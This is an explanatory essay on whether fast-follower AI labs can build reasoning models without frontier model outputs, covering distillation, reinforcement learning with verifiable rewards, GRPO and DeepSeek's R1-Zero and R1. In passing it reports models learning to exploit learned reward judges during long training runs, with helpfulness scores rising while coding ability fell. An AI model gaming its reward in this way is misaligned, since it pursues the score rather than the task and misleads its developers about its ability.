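# Can fast-follower AI labs advance reasoning without frontier model outputs?

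## What does it mean to do without frontier model outputs?

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time, and a few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fast followers are labs that match those models some months later and seldom reach a new capability first. They include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and most of them have far less computing power than the leaders. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese lab, combined.

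One common explanation for how followers keep up is that they train on frontier outputs, meaning anything a frontier model returns to a user, such as an answer, its reasoning, a piece of code, or a grade on someone else's work. Whether followers could advance without those outputs has become a policy question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow how fast their models improve. A slowdown by the leaders would slow everyone if followers depend on their outputs, but otherwise the leaders may just lose their lead.

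### How a lab makes a reasoning model

Most labs keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published everything about its Olmo 3 models, including the data. This makes the models a good worked example, even though they are small and well behind the frontier.

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the time. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material. This took a little over six weeks on up to 1,024 GPUs.

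The next stage is mid-training, a shorter run on selected material. The term is used loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pre-training and the final stages, usually with more data than the final stages and less than pre-training. Labs use it to strengthen particular skills, which *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists as mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents. Olmo 3's mid-training mix contained 100 billion tokens, and the team deliberately included reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini generated some of these traces. In a short trial run, adding one dataset of reasoning traces raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by about 14 points.

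At this point the lab has a base model, which predicts text but has not yet been trained specifically to follow instructions or to reason. As Olmo 3 shows, its training data may already include a good deal of reasoning generated by another company's model, so a lab that says it started from "just" a base model may still have trained on another model's outputs.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example responses, which for a reasoning model are reasoning traces followed by answers. Examples used for SFT before reinforcement learning are called cold-start data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, says Western labs get these examples by paying human experts, through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. It says Chinese labs mostly take the text from Western models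 because that is much cheaper, but that China has plenty of experts who could do the same work if necessary.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Olmo 3 has preference tuning just before it, which teaches the model to favour better responses over worse ones. In RLVR, the lab gives the model a problem whose result a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass unit tests. The model writes several attempts, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make text like that in the right attempts more probable. Nobody supplies a worked solution. The Olmo team spent about five days on this stage, then continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and got a stronger model.

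In reinforcement learning, the attempts have to come from the model being trained. Researchers call such data on-policy, and text from any other model off-policy. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, one of Olmo 3's developers, points out that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that a lab cannot get them from another lab's model. This is the main technical reason to doubt that followers simply copy.

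RLVR works only if some of the model's attempts succeed. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, a batch of 64 tries has about a 47% chance of containing a success. With p at 0.01%, the chance is 0.6%, and nearly all of the computation is wasted. Cold-start data raises p before RLVR begins. A lab without it can sample many attempts, keep the correct ones, fine-tune on those and repeat. The Zyphra writer, a practitioner who gives no measurements, says that this works but is somewhat wasteful of compute, and that the initial signal is rarely the bottleneck. In the writer's judgement, the harder problems are building varied tasks that the model cannot cheat on and reliable checks, which a lab has to do itself.

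### What o1 revealed

OpenAI's o1 was the first public demonstration that reinforcement learning and longer thinking can improve a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and also rose when the model had longer to think about each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

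OpenAI did not show anyone the traces and instead gave users a summary written by a model. Its reasons included user experience, the wish to monitor unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation, and "competitive advantage". Rivals learned that long reasoning worked and that large-scale reinforcement learning produced it, but they had no raw reasoning to copy. Epoch AI notes that several labs had their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

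### Distillation, strict and loose

In its original, strict sense, distillation means training one language model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability T(v) to every token v in its vocabulary, and the student is trained to minimise −Σ T(v) log S(v), where S(v) is its own probability for v. For example, after the words "the capital of Australia is", the teacher might put 97% on Canberra, 2% on Sydney and the remaining 1% on all other tokens, and the student would learn to match those probabilities.

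A follower usually reaches a frontier model through an API, an interface that takes in a prompt and sends back text. Interconnects explains that this rules out the strict method, because the API does not expose the information it requires. The follower sees the token "Canberra" but not the probabilities of the alternatives, so the student can only minimise −log S(y), where y is the returned token. If the API samples tokens according to T, this loss equals the strict method's loss on average. Plain text therefore provides the same training signal with more noise, and the follower needs more of it. Hidden reasoning traces are a bigger obstacle, because the API does not return their text at all.

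In everyday usage, distillation now means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Most of the dispute over fast followers concerns this looser sense. The practice is not improper in itself. Frontier labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Anthropic called the method legitimate in the same statement that accused three Chinese labs of abusing it.

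### How a follower can depend on a leader

Copying reasoning is only the most obvious route.

- A follower can train on a frontier model's reasoning traces, if the leader displays them or the follower finds a way round the concealment. Lambert thinks that fear of this is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's.
- It can train on final answers, which no leader can hide from paying customers. These include finished code and the sequence of actions that a model takes when it operates software.
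- It can put a frontier model to work. The model might grade the follower's own attempts against a rubric, so that its grades become the reward in reinforcement learning, or it might help to write the training code. Neither use need leave any frontier text in the training data, so a search of that data could miss it.
- It can pick up AI-written text by accident, in pages collected from the web. The Zyphra writer doubts on these grounds that Microsoft managed to remove every reasoning trace from the data for a recent model, because they are now "plastered all over the internet".
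- It can take ideas, from papers, from gossip, from people who change jobs, or from the bare fact that a rival's product works. An idea is not an output. A lab could shut out every word that a frontier model ever wrote and still profit from knowing that o1 succeeded. Leaders borrow ideas too, and the followers publish more of theirs.

A lab can truthfully say that it used no frontier reasoning traces even if it used a frontier model as a grader, so any claim of independence needs to specify which of these uses it rules out. Independence from frontier outputs is also narrower than independence from the leading labs or their country. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists distillation and help from US models among the ways Chinese models have benefited from the United States, alongside smuggled chips, purchased training environments,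 espionage and returning researchers. Cutting off the outputs would not remove these other benefits.

### Reaching, passing and keeping pace

People who argue about whether followers need frontier outputs often conflate three questions. Can a follower reach a level a leader has already shown to be possible? Can it go beyond that level? How much slower would it be without those outputs?

If one lab matches o1's accuracy without using any text from frontier models, that shows it can be done, regardless of what other labs did. But that lab already knew that o1's accuracy was achievable and roughly how to achieve it, so we can't infer much from its success about whether it could have gone further than anyone else. Epoch AI similarly says that, of the ways a lab with little compute can keep up, only inventing better methods and data gives it a chance of overtaking its rivals, while copying ideas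 and using rivals' outputs mainly help it catch up.

Lambert is less sure that training on a teacher model's outputs caps how good the student can get. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus for a time, and he credits much of that to distillation from Opus. So a student can pass its teacher, though he calls this unlikely for Chinese labs. The example is weaker evidence for outside labs, because Anthropic owned both models and could use anything it wanted from Opus, which an outsider with an API account cannot do.

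The question of speed is the hardest to answer, because it requires comparing a lab that uses frontier model outputs with the same lab without them. It also matters most for what happens if a leading lab slows down.

### The pause claim

Suppose a leader pauses, meaning it deliberately halts or slows the training of more capable models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues against the view that Chinese progress would "cease or substantially slow down" without access to US models, a phrase that contains two claims of very different strength. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on US progress, the United States might slow AI progress worldwide by slowing its own, without a treaty, though it describes this as speculation without much empirical grounding. The strong form of the argument is as follows.

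1. Followers' gains in reasoning come from frontier outputs.
2. The outputs of a given model can lift a follower to about that model's level and no further.
3. While the leader pauses, followers get no outputs from any better model.
4. Followers have nothing else that could take the place of those outputs.
5. Therefore followers will climb to the level of the best model they can use, and stall there.

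The weak form keeps the third premise and relaxes the others. Frontier outputs supply part of the gains, they help less as the follower catches up to the model that produced them, and substitutes exist but are slower or more expensive. Followers then continue past the leader's last model, but more slowly. Little changes under either form on the first day of a pause, because a follower six months behind still has that gap to close using outputs it can already get.

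The first premise has some prominent support. Anthropic says Chinese labs are close behind because of "large-scale distillation attacks" and loopholes in US export controls on chips. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies, but that several other factors, including the inventiveness of their own scientists, are "at least as important". If she is right, the strong form fails at this premise and the weak form survives.

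The third premise depends largely on what exactly stops. Amodei's proposal "does not mean halting model training", and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, defines pacing as running research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. Under either plan, followers would still get better outputs, but later. If one company paused alone, its competitors could still sell access to their newer models. A halt to releases, however, would cut followers off from new outputs even if the leader kept training in private, and *America First* presents such a halt as a way for US companies to slow the public frontier and keep their lead.

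The strong and weak forms differ most on the remaining premise, that followers have no substitute for frontier model outputs. There is direct evidence on this premise, starting with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no cold-start data.

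## Can reinforcement learning alone turn a base model into a reasoning model?

DeepSeek released R1-Zero in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI announced o1, and described it in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in Nature that September, reports that reinforcement learning alone raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above the 74% OpenAI had reported for o1.

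Both papers also cover R1, which is easy to confuse with R1-Zero. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero as an experiment, without example reasoning traces. It then used such traces to train R1, the finished product.

### What DeepSeek supplied

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It put each question into a short template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant and tells the assistant to think first and then answer, with tags around each part. The team deliberately left out advice on how to think, such as checking the work or trying a second approach, to see whether the model would develop these habits without being told to.

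The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists DeepSeek's reasoning problems: about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A program could check the answers to all of them. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. The model therefore got a good deal of help from well-chosen problems with known answers or tests, but it never got an example of how to get from a problem to its answer.

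The reward for each attempt gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning inside the tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs. The supplement gives an example from the later work on R1, where scores from a learned judge of helpfulness kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

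Every training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over the full 10,400 steps, that makes about 5.3 million attempts.

The run could do without cold-start data because the base model was already right some of the time. If a model solves a problem on 15.6% of tries, the pass@k formula gives it a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 tries. The 15.6% is the base model's average over the AIME, so it will have done far worse on the hardest problems. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base and several smaller base models eight tries at each of 500 competition problems. They concluded that all of the models found correct answers often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

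### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from an attempt by calculating how much better or worse the attempt went than expected. Researchers call this difference the advantage. The algorithm makes the attempt's text more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

The standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a second neural network, the value model, which learns to predict the final reward from a partly written response. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. Long reasoning also makes the final reward difficult to predict, because the model being trained may make a mistake and correct it a page later.

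Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does away with the value model. It samples a group of G attempts at the same question and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The two successes together have the same total weight in the update as the six failures. Rarer successes get larger advantages, so a single right answer among 16 attempts gets about +3.87.

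If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. (The formula then divides zero by zero, so programmers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator.) This is why the choice of problems matters so much, and why some later teams discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, uses a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if it contains at least one right and one wrong answer. R1-Zero could still learn the format from a group of wrong answers if some attempts used the tags correctly and others didn't.

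The full objective, which training tries to maximise, adds two safeguards. For each attempt, let ρ_i be the probability that the current model gives to that text, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D,

where clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) means ρ_i held between those two limits.

The ratio ρ_i starts at 1 and drifts as the model is updated. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time, then updated the model 16 times on successive portions of them, so by the last update the model differed slightly from the one that had written them. Clipping limits how far any one batch can move the model. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, a right attempt from the example above contributes 1.73 at first and at most 1.2 × 1.73, or 2.08. Once the text has become 20% more probable, making it more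 probable still does not increase the objective. DeepSeek used a much looser limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, setting ε to 10, so the upper limit took effect only when text had become eleven times as probable. It found that low values blocked learning from many tokens and that higher ones risked instability.

The last term, β D, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. D is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It equals x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the text divided by the current model's, so it is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the current model gives a text half the probability that the reference does, x is 2 and D is about 0.31. For R1-Zero β was 0.001, so the penalty would be about 0.0003, which is tiny compared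 with an advantage of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Together, the small penalty and the updated reference meant that R1-Zero could move far from the base model.

### What DeepSeek owed to o1

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* credits GRPO to Junxiao Song, a DeepSeek researcher who also introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics.

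The early experiment was much more modest than R1-Zero. It started from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. It used a learned reward model and capped each response at 1,024 tokens. The model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek kept the algorithm but dropped the fine-tuning, replaced the learned reward with rules, and eventually allowed responses 64 times as long.

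DeepSeek's preprint credits OpenAI's o1 with being first to improve reasoning by lengthening it, and says that no earlier attempt by other researchers had matched o1's general performance. OpenAI had not said how it trained o1 beyond naming large-scale reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek had to work out the rest itself, and it reports two approaches that failed. It tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but had trouble defining a step and judging whether one was correct. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, but found that text has far too many possible continuations to search in the same way.

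GRPO was not essential either. DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a smaller model and found that PPO did considerably worse with one setting at its usual value, but nearly as well after DeepSeek tuned that setting. GRPO mainly reduces the computing resources needed for training and makes it easier to set up, which matters more to a lab short of chips.

### How well R1-Zero reasoned

The preprint and the Nature paper agree on where R1-Zero started on the 2024 AIME but differ on where it finished.

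| Measure | Preprint, January 2025 | Nature, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, before training | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| One attempt, after training | 71.0% | 77.9% |
| Majority vote, after training | 86.7% | 86.7% |

In a majority vote, the model answers each problem many times and its most common answer is scored. The preprint used 64 answers per problem, while a label in the Nature paper indicates 16.

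Neither paper explains the gap between 71.0% and 77.9%. The preprint may have reported an earlier version of the model. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and accuracy jumped. R1-Zero's final score was just below or just above o1's 74%, depending on the paper. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model DeepSeek built from the same base with conventional methods, scored 39.2%.

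DeepSeek-V3-Base may have been trained on the 2024 AIME problems, because its training data runs to July 2024, several months after the exam. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with any test question, but it says this cannot catch paraphrases. A better check is the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, which took place after the data ends. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it and DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2%, so memorised problems can't explain most of the improvement.

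R1-Zero did less well at programming. It solved 50.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest questions, while o1 solved 63.4%. R1-Zero's rating on the contest site Codeforces was 1,444, compared with 1,843 for o1.

### Longer answers and self-checking

As training went on, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour length. The model also began to recheck its own work. In an example that DeepSeek printed, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" partway through an equation, then goes back over its steps.

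DeepSeek tried to measure reflection by counting words such as "mistake", "verify" and "retry" throughout training, using a list that three people chose. The count rose five- to sevenfold. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000.

This is weaker evidence of a new skill than it looks. The responses had become many times longer, so they would contain more of these words even if the model used them at a constant rate. The surge in "wait" also came around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

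Liu and colleagues cast more doubt on the idea that reinforcement learning created the self-checking. When they ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no reinforcement learning, it already checked its own work a fair amount. In one answer it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero checked itself more often, but its self-checking answers were not necessarily more accurate.

Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in GRPO that may account for some of the growth in response length. The original algorithm divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens in it. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 takes a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Their modified version of GRPO, one of several later ones, removes the division. With it, wrong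 answers stopped getting longer and the model reasoned about as well as with the original.

The gain in accuracy still stands, but this evidence suggests that reinforcement learning made existing habits more frequent and more useful, and that the base model had already learned them from its training text. DeepSeek similarly says that V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, which let it generate plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen.

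R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-response. The model was poor at following instructions and answering open-ended questions, which its training had not covered.

### How R1 differs

DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, in four stages.

1. It fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand cold-start traces. To make them, it sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same manner, and people checked the results.
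2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This made the model slightly less accurate but easier to read.
3. It sampled many solutions from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones, a procedure that researchers call rejection sampling. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other subjects, then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it afresh on the whole collection.
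4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. The last 400 included learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek kept this part short because the model began to exploit those rewards.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
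| Chinese olympiad 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred responses (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 is far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and at programming contests. It is not clearly better at mathematics and science: it scores two points higher on the AIME, but nine lower on the Chinese olympiad and four lower on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek therefore did not need the cold-start traces for reasoning in these subjects. According to the supplement, the reason for using them was "primarily product-driven".

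The first stage also shows how much traces can help. A few thousand of them raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% before it had any reinforcement learning of its own. These traces came mostly from R1-Zero, so DeepSeek had already done the reinforcement learning needed to produce them.

R1's independence from other companies' models is harder to establish than R1-Zero's, because much more text went into it. The preprint says the team tried several ways of collecting cold-start data, including "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers", but does not name the models. The Nature supplement names R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3. But R1 also reused part of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data, and its safety training used responses from models that DeepSeek does not identify. These doubts do not apply to R1-Zero, because its only training after the base model was on its own attempts.

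### What it cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. R1 took about another 80 hours on the same number of GPUs. In the supplement, DeepSeek calculates the cost of both runs by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour.

| Item | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
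| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero's share works out at about four cents per attempt. These figures cover only the final runs. They exclude the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the project depended on, as well as trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, failed approaches, annotators and researchers' salaries. Repeating the whole project from scratch would cost far more than $294,000. But for a lab that already has a strong base model, the extra computing is cheap, so lack of money or chips would not force it to copy someone else's traces.

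### Has anyone else done it?

DeepSeek published R1-Zero's parameters, so outsiders can test the finished model. But they cannot inspect the training run, so they have only DeepSeek's word that it used no example traces. If other teams get similar results from the same method, there is less reason to suspect that DeepSeek used something it didn't disclose.

The closest match comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, a project by the Chinese AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University. They took Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available base model from Alibaba, and applied reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning beforehand. They used PPO instead of GRPO, no KL penalty, and a reward for correct answers only. DeepSeek had run its own method on the same base model, which allows a direct comparison. On the 2024 AIME, Hu and colleagues' model scored 48.1% and DeepSeek's scored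 47.0%. The results on two other tests were also within a point of each other. (DeepSeek got a much higher score from this base model by training it on R1's traces instead.)

Hu and colleagues used roughly 10 million attempts over the whole run, and DeepSeek used a little over 5 million, so their method was not more efficient by that measure. They emphasise that they needed only a tenth as many training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 attempts, compared with DeepSeek's 512. They published their code, data and parameters, so anyone can check that they used no traces in this stage.

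The same training on smaller models from the same family produced AIME scores of 17.9% with 7 billion parameters, 3.5% with 1.5 billion and 1.0% with half a billion. Reinforcement learning improved all three, but the weak base models still reasoned poorly.

Many of the early replications are weakened by their use of Qwen models. Liu and colleagues found that the mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 readily answer questions without a template, and that their average scores are about 60% higher that way than with the traditional method of showing a few worked examples first. They suspect that Alibaba included question-and-answer text in pre-training. If so, these models had already had something like supervised fine-tuning, and a successful run on them is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone is enough. Liu and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 43.3% on the AIME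 after 27 hours on eight GPUs, started from one of these. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the models they tested to answer a question instead of continuing the text, and they describe it as a nearly pure base model.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) partly answers this objection. It covers ten base models, including some outside the Qwen family, and finds gains for most of them. Longer responses did not always come with more self-checking, which fits the doubts about R1-Zero's "aha moment". Liu and colleagues also trained a small Llama model from Meta and found that extra pre-training on mathematics raised the level that reinforcement learning could reach.

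### What the run settles

R1-Zero shows that followers have a substitute for frontier outputs on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained it to roughly o1's level in mathematics without using anyone's example traces, and Hu and colleagues' open replication makes the result hard to dismiss as a trick or a misreport.

Reinforcement learning alone achieved less on other kinds of work. DeepSeek says that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that reinforcement learning without them "remains an open challenge". Software engineering can be checked with tests, but they took so long to run that DeepSeek did little training on it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults to fix, R1-Zero scored 43.2%, barely above DeepSeek-V3's 42.0%. In early 2025, a follower would therefore have had more to gain from a leader's outputs on such tasks than in mathematics.

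R1-Zero also does not show whether DeepSeek could have gone further if no lab had been ahead of it. Its training was independent of other labs' models only from the base model onwards. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

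## Did frontier outputs get in through the base model?

R1-Zero learned only from its own attempts, but these were useful only because of what its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already learned. DeepSeek trained that base model on web pages and e-books, and by 2024 the web contained plenty of text written by ChatGPT and its competitors. A sceptic can therefore accept DeepSeek's account of the reinforcement learning and still argue that the base model picked up its reasoning from pages written by OpenAI's models, and that reinforcement learning only brought it out.

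In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the Nature paper, explains that training can make a right answer more likely only if the base model already guesses it some of the time. The article adds that DeepSeek-V3-Base may have guessed well partly because its data included other companies' outputs.

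The base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems per try, which by a rough calculation gives a 93% chance of at least one success in a group of 16 tries. If it would have solved only 5% without any AI-written text, that chance would fall to 56%, and at 1% it would fall to 15%. Training would waste more computation, especially early on, but the model would still have successes to learn from. AI text would be indispensable only if the base model would almost never have solved a problem without it.

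### What DeepSeek told the referees

In January 2025, press reports said that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told referees during Nature's peer review that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1's base model, like most others, learned from the web and so will have taken in whatever AI-written text was already there.

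Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, another of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But he thought other labs' replications showed that its method probably works well enough without them.

In the paper's supplement, Guo and colleagues say they added no synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates for use in training, to the base model's training data. But they say some of the web pages in that data contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and they accept that the base model may therefore have learned indirectly from other companies' models. They also say they did not intentionally add text from OpenAI's models during the cooldown, the last stretch of pre-training.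 This assurance is important because a lab would naturally add reasoning examples at a late stage, as the Olmo 3 team did.

Outsiders can't check these statements because DeepSeek has not published the data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which grades the company on how much it discloses, gives it 0 for explaining how it acquires data. The report also quotes DeepSeek as saying that it licenses proprietary datasets from other companies. This seems to conflict with a base model trained "exclusively" on web pages and e-books, though the licensed data may have gone into other models.

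### Three things a base model might have absorbed

A base model can improve a lot with a little reinforcement learning for at least three reasons, which are easy to confuse.

- **AI text.** The training data contained worked answers from other models, and the base model learned to reason partly from those.
- **Leaked test questions.** The training data contained the benchmark's own problems, perhaps with solutions, and reinforcement learning made the model better at recalling them.
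- **Human text.** People have been publishing textbooks, contest solutions, forum arguments and commented code for decades, including plenty of mistakes and corrections. The base model learned to reason from these.

The base model's training data would make a follower dependent on a leader only if it included text from the leader's models. A follower that learned from human text or its own models' output could carry on without the leader. Leaked test questions would inflate the follower's scores, but they would not make its real abilities depend on anyone else.

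### Could the base model have learned from o1?

Frontier reasoning outputs probably did not get in through the base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base's data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, and OpenAI kept o1's reasoning traces hidden. The AI text in the data must therefore have come mostly from older models such as GPT-4, which gave short worked answers.

These models were poor sources of long reasoning. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 24.7% of a set of competition problems from 2024, with answers averaging 711 tokens. They say that models of this kind rarely backtrack or check their own work. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the 2024 AIME, lower than DeepSeek-V3-Base scored before any reinforcement learning. GPT-4o's text may still have helped the base model set out solutions clearly, but R1-Zero's eventual accuracy was far beyond what GPT-4o could have demonstrated.

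DeepSeek also ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1. DeepSeek trained it with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The supplement compares the result, Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, with GPT-4o and with Alibaba's own conventionally fine-tuned version, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Exam | Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o |
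|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 22.3% | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 4.6% | not given |

The 2025 exam is the more informative test because it took place about six months after Alibaba released the base model. Neither o1's reasoning nor leaked questions can explain a good score on it.

The experiment has limits, though. DeepSeek gives no score for the base model, so the table doesn't show exactly how much reinforcement learning added. The trained model also scores only 18.1%, or five to six problems out of 30. And a base model from August 2024 could still have been trained on many GPT-4 answers, so the control rules out dependence on frontier reasoning traces but not on frontier outputs in general.

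### What random rewards bring out

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much ability is already in the base model by making the reward useless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a later mathematical base model from Alibaba, with GRPO for 300 steps, and changed only what earned a reward from one run to the next. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

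| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the base model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each attempt had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The model must already have had the ability they brought out.

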